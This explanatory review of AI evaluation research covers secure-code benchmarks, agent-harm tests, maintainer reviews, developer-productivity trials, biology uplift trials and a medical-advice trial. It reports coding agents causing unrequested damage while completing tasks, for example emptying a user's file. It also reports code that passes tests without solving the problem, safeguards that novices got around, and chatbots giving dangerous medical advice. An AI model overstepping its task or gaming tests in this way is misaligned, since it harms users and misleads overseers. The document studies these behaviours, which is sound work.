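Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 produced the same share of working code in Cursor, but GPT-5.5 produced more than twice as many secure solutions. A company that compared them by the usual measure, whether the code works, would have had no reason to prefer GPT-5.5.

Across all 21 pairs on the May list, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.68. Much of it comes from weak models that seldom produced working code, because code that doesn't work can't count as secure. Among the 14 pairs that solved at least 60 percent of the tasks, the correlation is about −0.1, so the ordinary score did not help predict which of them wrote more secure code. The leading models have since improved on both scores, so the two are somewhat related over longer periods.

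The secure scores also depend on how Endor Labs treats contamination, since the repairs are public and a model may remember them. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, gives both versions. If remembered repairs count, Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 by 46.4 to 41.3 percent. Without them, Fable 5.1 leads by 37.4 to 32.4 percent, which is the better guide to new software. (Its score in the table is half a point lower because Endor Labs published a slightly different figure a few days later.)

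As in the hacking tests, the software around the model affects scores. The earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 19.6 percent for secure code in Claude Code, while *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports 29 percent in Cursor.

Scoring code with tests sometimes passes unsafe code and sometimes rejects safe code. Endor Labs found that its old scoring program had passed a solution that failed the one security test that mattered, because the program counted failures without checking which tests they came from. OpenAI points out that other tests reject safe code because developers write them to check their own particular fix. Zhao and colleagues checked all their security tests by hand for this problem, and Endor Labs leaves the worst cases out of its scores.

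New code that passes SusVibes lacks the one historical vulnerability it was tested for, but it could have others. Like most of the safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, SusVibes also counts every failure equally, whether the flaw leaks usernames or lets a stranger run commands on the server.

### Damage during a successful task

A coding agent can also do damage while it works, because it often has permission to delete files and change a computer's settings. In *VERIHARM-BENCH*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (November 2026) measured how often an agent completes a harmless request but causes unintended harm on the way, which they call "harmful success".

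In one task, the user wants a script that appends a second file to a first, renumbers the lines, and can be run again without adding the same text twice. The agent copies the text across and then empties the second file, so that a second run has nothing left to add. The merged file is correct and the task's test passes, but the user never asked for the second file to be emptied.

To make such tasks, Chen and colleagues took 200 ordinary ones and had a language model slightly change each request without making it ask for anything harmful. The model also wrote a test to detect a particular kind of damage. An agent then tried the altered task, and the team kept it as a candidate if the agent both completed it and did the damage. Otherwise the model could revise the wording, up to five attempts in all. This produced 1,046 candidates, and the team kept the 150 that two language models rated highest.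 They then tested four stronger agents that had not been used in this process.

| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it and did the damage | Completed it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

Opus 4.8 was the best at completing tasks and did damage the most often. Its damage rate was almost 16 points higher than that of Opus 5, the next highest, which is too large a gap to put down to chance. The agents differed in how they chose to do the job, since the file task, for instance, has solutions that leave the second file alone. VeriHarm-Bench therefore mostly measures propensity rather than ability.

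Chen and colleagues kept only requests that had already led a weaker agent into trouble, so agents should not be expected to do damage in 58 percent of everyday tasks. Even when a model deliberately searched for wording that would cause harm, its first attempt worked only 16 or 21 percent of the time, depending on which model did the searching. The results do show that the selected requests also lead stronger agents into trouble, and that completing a task is no sign that an agent has avoided harm.

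Some of the tasks are also questionable. Human reviewers judged 84 percent of a sample of 25 tasks valid, meaning the request was realistic, the harm was outside what the user would expect, and the test detected it correctly. If 16 percent of all the tasks are invalid and every run on them was counted as harmful, about 42 percent of runs would still have ended in real harmful success. The damage happened inside isolated test environments, unlike in the cases where agents have reached outside systems.

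### Code that maintainers would reject

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which proposed changes to accept, and they may reject code that passes the tests. METR (2026) asked four maintainers to judge 296 changes written by AI. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and dealt with 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

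The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR used this rate as the baseline, so if maintainers would accept 34 percent of a model's solutions, the model scores 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points below their scores from the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before it. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

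This evidence is about usefulness and bears on harm only indirectly. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, which harmed nobody. Others broke something else in the program or failed to solve the problem, and could have caused trouble for users if maintainers hadn't rejected them. The study is more relevant to harm where nobody reviews the code, which is by definition the case in vibe coding. Zhao and colleagues cite a survey in which 75 percent of respondents used vibe coding.

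The study may also underestimate the models. They had one attempt each, while human contributors usually get comments and try again, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The benchmark did detect real progress, since maintainers would have accepted many more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from 3.5 Sonnet. However, 3.7 Sonnet also wrote more changes that passed the tests without properly solving the problem.

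Some newer benchmarks include maintainers' judgement in the score. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one in which a solution fails if it has any fault that would make a maintainer reject it. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition makes a coding agent, and it picked those 50 tasks for their difficulty, so the figure can't be compared with a SWE-bench score. It does show that a test can still leave room for improvement when models are close to the maximum score on easier ones.

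### How much AI speeds up programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run by METR. It tested whether AI saves programmers a lot of time, as one might expect if models can fix half of the problems in a benchmark. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects where they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

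The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent longer, so the slowdown could have been small, though the interval rules out a 20 percent saving. The best models of the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own, but anyone who took that as a sign that AI would speed up the developers would have been wrong.

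That result is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

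METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that would have gained most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

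An independent reanalysis supports part of this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks for which developers had predicted a large saving. So the tasks that developers held back would probably have raised the average. But 12 percent is still modest, and the reanalysis couldn't include those missing tasks.

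Less rigorous evidence from 2026 points to larger gains:

- In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.
- From 5,305 records of work with Claude Code, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its staff did AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. A language model guessed how long the work would have taken by hand, and METR regards the result as a soft upper bound on the real gain.
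- Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents had at least doubled its researchers' output, though some of his METR colleagues disagree.

None of these studies measured harm. Faster coding can raise or lower it, because a programmer might use the time saved to produce more code or to check it. The early trial and the later evidence do show how quickly a measured link between a benchmark and real work can become outdated. In early 2025, benchmark scores made AI look more useful to experienced developers than it was. Someone still relying on the 19 percent slowdown in late 2026 would probably underestimate its usefulness.

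### Human mistakes and counts from the field

People write insecure code too, so a failure rate for AI means little without one for human programmers. For SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues chose only features that a person had first written with a security hole, and they confirmed that each original version worked but failed the security tests. The human programmers' secure rate on these tasks is zero because of how the tasks were chosen. Fable 5.1's rate of 37 percent and Claude Sonnet 4's 11.8 percent are both higher.

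SusVibes shows that the agents often repeat mistakes that people have already made and repaired. It doesn't show that AI is the safer programmer, because its tasks are features that people first wrote insecurely. People would have the same advantage if they rewrote features that AI had written insecurely. A fair comparison would give both the same new tasks, chosen without knowing who had failed them.

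METR's 68 percent is a fairer baseline for acceptability because the same maintainers judged the human and AI changes without knowing which was which. However, the human changes had already been reviewed once. Chen and colleagues report no human results for VeriHarm-Bench, and a hurried system administrator might well have emptied the second file.

Data from software in actual use would avoid these artificial comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cite reports of AI-written programs that exposed the secret keys to online services or had faulty login checks, and attackers have already exploited some of these flaws. These cases prove that the harm is real, but to estimate how common it is, we would also need to know how much code AI has written. To tell whether human programmers would have done better, we would need the number of flaws in their code and the amount of code they wrote.

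One possible denominator is the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes to a program. In early 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of commits on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, at about 4 percent. As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers traced 1,000 newly reported security holes to the commits that caused them. If 40 came from Claude Code, its commits would be about as risky as the average, and if 100 did, they would be about two and a half times as risky.

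Even this calculation would be rough. Commits can range from a single changed word to a thousand added lines. People have had years longer to find flaws in old code than in recent AI code. The 4 percent figure covers only one tool and excludes code that programmers copied from a chatbot and saved under their own names. Outages would need a different denominator, such as the number of software releases, because one bad release can take down a service however many commits it contains.

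The record of human mistakes has a similar gap. Zhao and colleagues started with more than 20,000 fixes for security holes in open-source projects over ten years, mostly from before coding agents were common. These fixes show that people write insecure code, but nobody can calculate how often without knowing how many features people wrote safely.

The total number of flaws also depends on the amount of code, which AI changes. If an organisation merges eight times as much code, as Anthropic did, and the new code has a quarter as many flaws per line, it still ends up with twice as many flaws. A benchmark that scores one task at a time would measure the lower flaw rate but not the higher total.

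## Laboratory and planning trials on biological knowledge

A programmer can run AI-written code and often see within seconds whether it works. Checking a model's advice on biology takes much longer, because someone has to follow it in a laboratory. Most researchers have therefore asked people only to answer questions or write plans with a model's help, and compared them with people who had only the internet. One large trial had its participants work in a laboratory.

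### The Active Site trial

In April 2025, o3 outscored expert virologists on VCT. Nobody knew then whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them, according to an article for METR (2026) by an organiser of a trial that tested this. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial with 153 novices between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

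Four in five participants were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences, but none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to an internet group and 77 to an AI group. Both groups could use search engines, videos, textbooks and journals. The AI group could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters switched off. The organisers blocked AI tools for the internet group, including the AI summaries in search results.

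The participants then worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers chose low-risk materials and kept the tasks unconnected, so that nobody could combine them into something dangerous. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

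The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had announced in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group did so. The table also shows how many people reached a partial goal, which the team had set for most of the tasks.

| Task | Succeeded, internet | Succeeded, AI | Partial goal, internet | Partial goal, AI |
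|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | – | – |
| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 64% | 75% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 24% | 29% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | – | – |

The result surprised many experts, who had expected the models to help more. Despite o3's test scores, that summer's models did not turn novices into competent virologists over an eight-week course of work.

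### What nine completions can show

From pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks, or about 45 people in total, but only nine did. With so few successes, chance can change which group ranks higher, and two more in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter, or multiplying it by about two and a half. If AI doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, a trial with these numbers would detect the effect only 36 percent of the time. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 percent, the trial would detect the effect 73 percent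 of the time. The main result is thus moderate evidence against the large effect the team had planned for, but very weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the comparison group. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and chance would produce a gap at least that large 2.5 percent of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. But the team tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for multiple tests. With four independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is a 19 percent chance that at least one will reach it by chance even if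 the models make no difference.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helped at all at 85.5 percent. They added this analysis because few people had completed the tasks, which makes it weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance, but it still suggests that a fourfold gain is unlikely.

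The AI group was ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, the exception being the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* counts the steps differently and gives 16 of 17.) The steps aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Someone who never starts a task fails every step of it, so a group with more starters will tend to lead throughout. The models probably helped people get started and get further.

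The trial also differed from a real attempt to make a dangerous virus. It was easier in some ways, because the organisers supplied an equipped laboratory, participants never had to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a single project, and the virus they produced was easier to make than influenza. But it was more restrictive in the time it allowed. Participants worked half-days for eight weeks and weren't allowed to study at home, while a determined attacker could spend years on the problem.

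### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The original figures for the DNA task suggested that the novices had understood what to do but lacked the practical skill to do it, which was plausible because laboratory work depends heavily on practice. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to decide which pieces of DNA to join and by which method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues initially counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task.

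In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND published a reanalysis based on the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, explain that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, of which only some were right, and had then used the wrong ones. Going by what each person used in their last attempt, the 77 members of the AI group divide as follows:

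- 17 never requested materials.
- 31 used the wrong pieces or an unsuitable method.
- 17 had a workable plan but didn't manage to carry it out.
- 12 succeeded.

Only 29 of the 56 people, then, had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded at the hands-on stage. That is a success rate of 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent you get by counting all 56. More people failed because of a bad plan than because they couldn't carry out a good one.

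The conversations show that many of the bad plans came from the models, which often gave incorrect advice about a problem that required no manual skill. If all 60 people who requested materials had received a workable plan, and 41 percent of them had carried it out, about 25 of the 77 would have succeeded, or 32 percent, compared with 18 percent in the internet group. That calculation is optimistic, because the people who arrived at a good plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those with bad plans might have failed there anyway.

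Bad plans can't explain the whole result either. Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested correct materials at similar rates, so people without AI probably made many of the same mistakes. The models' errors help explain why the AI group didn't do better than the other group, but that is a narrower question than why most novices failed.

Since the decisive mistakes happened on a computer, a computer-based test could in principle have predicted them. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a related DNA design task. Human experts averaged 0.33 out of 1, while Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in every run. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which the Active Site participants could use, beat the median expert. The tasks weren't identical, and the agents also had programming tools, so they could check a sequence instead of judging it by reading. A model that scores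 well with such tools may still mislead a beginner who asks it a vague question in a chat window.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope much better with poorly written questions. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a new trial might find more uplift, but this expectation is based on the quality of the models' answers, and the original trial showed that good answers don't necessarily lead to success in a laboratory. Active Site has said that it intends to repeat the trial, but as of early December 2026 it doesn't seem to have published a repeat with newer models.

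### Trials that end on the screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI helped novices on eight sets of biology problems, including VCT and LAB-Bench. Novices with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four tests with available expert scores.

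Like the Active Site participants, these novices used models from the first half of 2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the much larger effect can't be due to newer models. The main difference is that Zhang and colleagues' tasks ended when the participant submitted an answer or a piece of code.

Some of the difference comes from the baseline success rates. More than half of Active Site's internet group managed to grow cells, so help could have multiplied their success rate by at most 1.8. Much larger ratios are possible on a hard test where unaided novices get few answers right. A fourfold gain on such a test could add about as many percentage points as a 1.2-fold gain in growing cells.

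The study also had few participants for its eight tests. Ten people without a scientific background answered the questions in six of the tests, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who could program, worked on the two tests with longer tasks, usually one task per person. The comparison with experts was uneven because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices generally had more. A few participants also found some of the questions online.

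On these tests, the models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. The fourfold gain is therefore close to an ordinary benchmark score, lowered by people's mistakes in passing on the models' answers. It shows that people with no training can obtain the knowledge that benchmarks measure, which was not certain beforehand. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The gain doesn't show what they could do with that knowledge.

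The AI Security Institute studied written protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. In late 2025 it reported that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. A feasible protocol is closer to a real experiment than a multiple-choice answer is, but the experiment still has to be carried out. In the DNA task, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan didn't get a working result.

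### Plans that nobody carried out

In other trials, participants have written plans for a whole attack, and the early trials found little benefit from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review of the field, cites an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant improvement, and a RAND exercise in which teams with and without AI produced plans of similar quality. The RAND exercise had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Still, models scored below experts on biology tests at the time, so both the trials and the tests suggested there was little to worry about yet.

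The largest planning study so far comes from Amazon, which tested one of its models before release. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 people write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The participants weren't experts, but those planning chemical, biological or radiological attacks had taken at least one relevant college course. Each played a fictional attacker with a limited budget. One group planned without AI on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second, another had AI from the start, and a third never had it. Experts then rated every plan without knowing whether AI had contributed.

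Gupta and colleagues set a strict standard for "material uplift." AI had to produce a statistically significant improvement of at least 10 percent of the scale on at least one measure, such as accuracy or the estimated chance of success. It had to do so both for people planning from scratch and for people revising a plan. AI met this standard only for radiological attacks, and biology showed the least uplift of the four areas. A model could still help without meeting the standard, for instance by improving existing plans but not new ones.

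Good instruction from the model didn't reliably lead to better plans. The experts rated its instruction as equal to or better than an expert teacher's in 69 percent of the chemical cases they assessed and 68 percent of the radiological ones, yet chemistry showed no material uplift. Someone who saw only the ratings would have expected the same result for chemical and radiological attacks. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since biology came last in both ratings, at 19 percent, and uplift.

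All these ratings are expert predictions that nobody can check, because carrying out the plans would be unethical. Across the different panels and groups, the lowest average estimate of the chance that a biological plan written with AI would lead to the release of a weapon was about 7 percent. Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters after the study, and reports that the new version no longer met the standard for any kind of attack.

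Anthropic has run smaller planning trials for several of its models. In May 2025, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet on a plan for acquiring biological weapons. This result contributed to the company's decision to turn on stronger protections. Later trials used biologists with doctoral-level training. Those with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as a group without AI on a virus reconstruction task. In a trial Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64 and those without AI scored 0.37, a ratio of 1.7.

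The participants, tasks and marking changed between trials, so the falling ratios don't mean that the models were becoming less useful. The ratios also don't show whether a plan would work, because a plan can earn twice as many marks as another and still contain a mistake that ruins it. In the Mythos Preview trial, even the best plans were not fully viable.

The table puts the trials in order of how far the task went.

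| Where the task ended | Trial | Participants | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or code | Zhang and colleagues | Novices | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Written protocol | AI Security Institute | Non-experts | Almost 5 times as likely to be feasible |
| Detailed written plan | Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Doctoral-level biologists | 1.7 times the score |
| Plan for a whole attack | Gupta and colleagues | People with some coursework | No material uplift in biology |
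| One laboratory task | Hong and colleagues | Novices | 1.42 times as likely to succeed (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Three core laboratory tasks | Hong and colleagues | Novices | 0.79 times as likely to succeed (0.24 to 2.62) |

The measured effect generally shrinks as the task gets closer to a physical result. The trials used different people, models and measures, so their exact numbers aren't comparable, and the last two estimates are uncertain enough to overlap with some of the others. But the two best-matched studies, Zhang and colleagues' and Active Site's, used models of the same generation and found very different effects. A developer could report a large uplift or almost none for the same model, depending on how close its test came to a physical result.

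### Tacit knowledge

The usual explanation for this pattern is tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put into words, such as keeping a sample sterile or recognising unhealthy cells by eye. If making a weapon depends on such skills, a model that communicates in text can't supply them, however well it scores. Some of the Active Site evidence fits this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text.

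Other results from the same trial don't fit. Growing cells is a classic example of a task people supposedly have to learn from a mentor, yet 55 percent of the internet group managed it without a teacher or AI. It was also the task where AI appeared to help most. The DNA task had a much lower success rate, and many people failed at the part they could do on a computer.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole protocol reliably, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees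 awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a genetic engineering competition each year as evidence that these skills are attainable.

Most of those students had teachers and often several years to learn. The Active Site trial is a better test of what people can teach themselves, and it supports only part of the argument. Most novices learned to measure liquids accurately and grow cells within eight weeks, but about one in seventeen completed all three core tasks, even with a supplied laboratory and an easy virus. Jia and colleagues work at SecureBio, which also took part in the reanalysis, so these criticisms of the tacit-knowledge explanation don't come from entirely separate groups.

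Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire difficult practical skills. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people who try and fail rarely become known. Making explosives also requires different skills from growing a virus.

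Machines could also make manual skill less important. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write programs for a robot that handles liquids, and the robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the task, apparently because it didn't always check its programs in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory a person showed it each error message until the program ran. The simulated score was therefore too low. But three experiments are a small sample, and a model that succeeded only 37 percent of the time would still have a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all three.

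*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in everyday language into experiments. People still built and configured it, prepared its materials and fixed some equipment failures. Its demonstrations didn't involve living cells, and Turner points out that its creators didn't measure how much it would help a novice. An attacker would also need access to such a laboratory, which may be harder to get than the skills it replaces.

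### Poor questions and weak models

Perhaps the models knew enough and the novices didn't know how to ask. Zhang and colleagues' finding that the models often did better alone supports this. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. METR adds in its article that people may need more time to learn to use AI well, and that other companies may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. A trial held soon after a model's release would miss both effects.

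In growing cells, neither the amount of text that participants exchanged with the models nor the number of pictures they uploaded predicted success. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit. The quality of the questions may also have mattered more than the quantity. Either way, telling novices to use AI more would probably not have changed the result much.

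Bad questions are partly a problem of weak models, because a good model can ask for missing details or work out what a confused user needs. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models were much worse at handling poor questions. VCT can't measure this ability, because its questions already include the relevant facts. A newer model might score only a few points higher on VCT and still be far more useful to beginners.

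Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so general disappointment with the work doesn't explain the difference. The AI group had presumably noticed some of the models' mistakes.

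By late 2026 these models were more than a year old, and trials of this kind are too slow to keep up with new releases. Developers launched four leading models while the Active Site trial was running, and participants received GPT-5 only in August. METR's article proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check whether the quicker benchmarks still predict anything. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of full-time work, and few teams have the necessary experience. Money is a smaller obstacle, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

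Without such repeats, the 2025 result becomes less useful every month. It is a good record of what novices could do with that summer's models and a baseline for later trials, but it is weak evidence about Mythos 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Whether experts gain more

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete beginners because they can ask precise questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice. Similarly, in OpenAI's GPT-4 study, access to the model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for biologists with doctorates and 0.25 points for students, though neither gain was statistically significant.

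Experts, however, may have less to gain from a model because they already know much of what it could tell them, and its mistakes could still set them back weeks. In the Active Site trial, prior experience with biology made no clear difference to how much AI helped people grow cells. But all the participants were close to beginners, so the trial can't show how much AI would help a trained virologist.

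The harm AI adds depends on how close a person already is to being able to cause it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI triples a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus, from one in a million to three in a million, and raises a trained biologist's chance from 10 to 15 percent. The biologist's chance grows by a smaller ratio, but in this example it would take 25,000 novices to add as much risk as one biologist. There are far more novices than virologists, which narrows the difference in total risk.

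*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons.

Anthropic's trials tested doctoral-level biologists, but only on writing a plan. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experienced biologists in a laboratory. Such a trial would be difficult, according to METR's article, because experts are harder to recruit than students, original research has no agreed measure of success, and work with possible military uses needs closer supervision. The article recommends starting pilot studies now because the methods will take time to develop.

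## Trials with members of the public seeking medical advice

Medical advice is easier to study than virology because its likely users are ordinary people, whom researchers can recruit by the hundreds. These users mean no harm, but someone with a dangerous illness may stay at home if a chatbot misleads them. Models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and developers often cite these as early evidence that a model is ready for medical use.

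### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two descriptions of someone falling ill at home and imagined being that person. They then chose the health service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice.

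Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right medical service for each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The cases included a brain haemorrhage, a blood clot in the lungs, gallstones, anaemia and a common cold. Each scenario contained irrelevant details about the person's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

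The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chat window connected to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers between August and October 2024. The team also gave the full scenarios and both questions directly to the models.

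| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right service, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time on average when working alone, but people using them did so less than 34.5 percent of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a success rate of up to about 48 percent. The control group was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

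However, participants with a model did not differ significantly from the control group in how often they picked the right service. Those with a model picked it less than 44.2 percent of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Even on their own, the models were mediocre at choosing a service, averaging 56.3 percent. That choice matters more to a patient's safety than the name of the illness. Testing the models on it would therefore have given some warning, while testing only diagnosis would have given almost none. The 60-point drop in naming conditions may also be exaggerated, because the scoring favoured long lists. An answer counted as correct if any condition on the list was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

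### How good advice got lost

The models named a relevant condition about 69 percent of the time in conversations with participants, compared with 95 percent when given the full scenario. When a model had named a relevant condition, the participant still failed to include one in their answer at least half the time.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. Novices in the laboratory trials also asked their models incomplete questions.

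The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model recommended calling a partial American phone number and then the Australian emergency number. In two cases, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant supplied more details.

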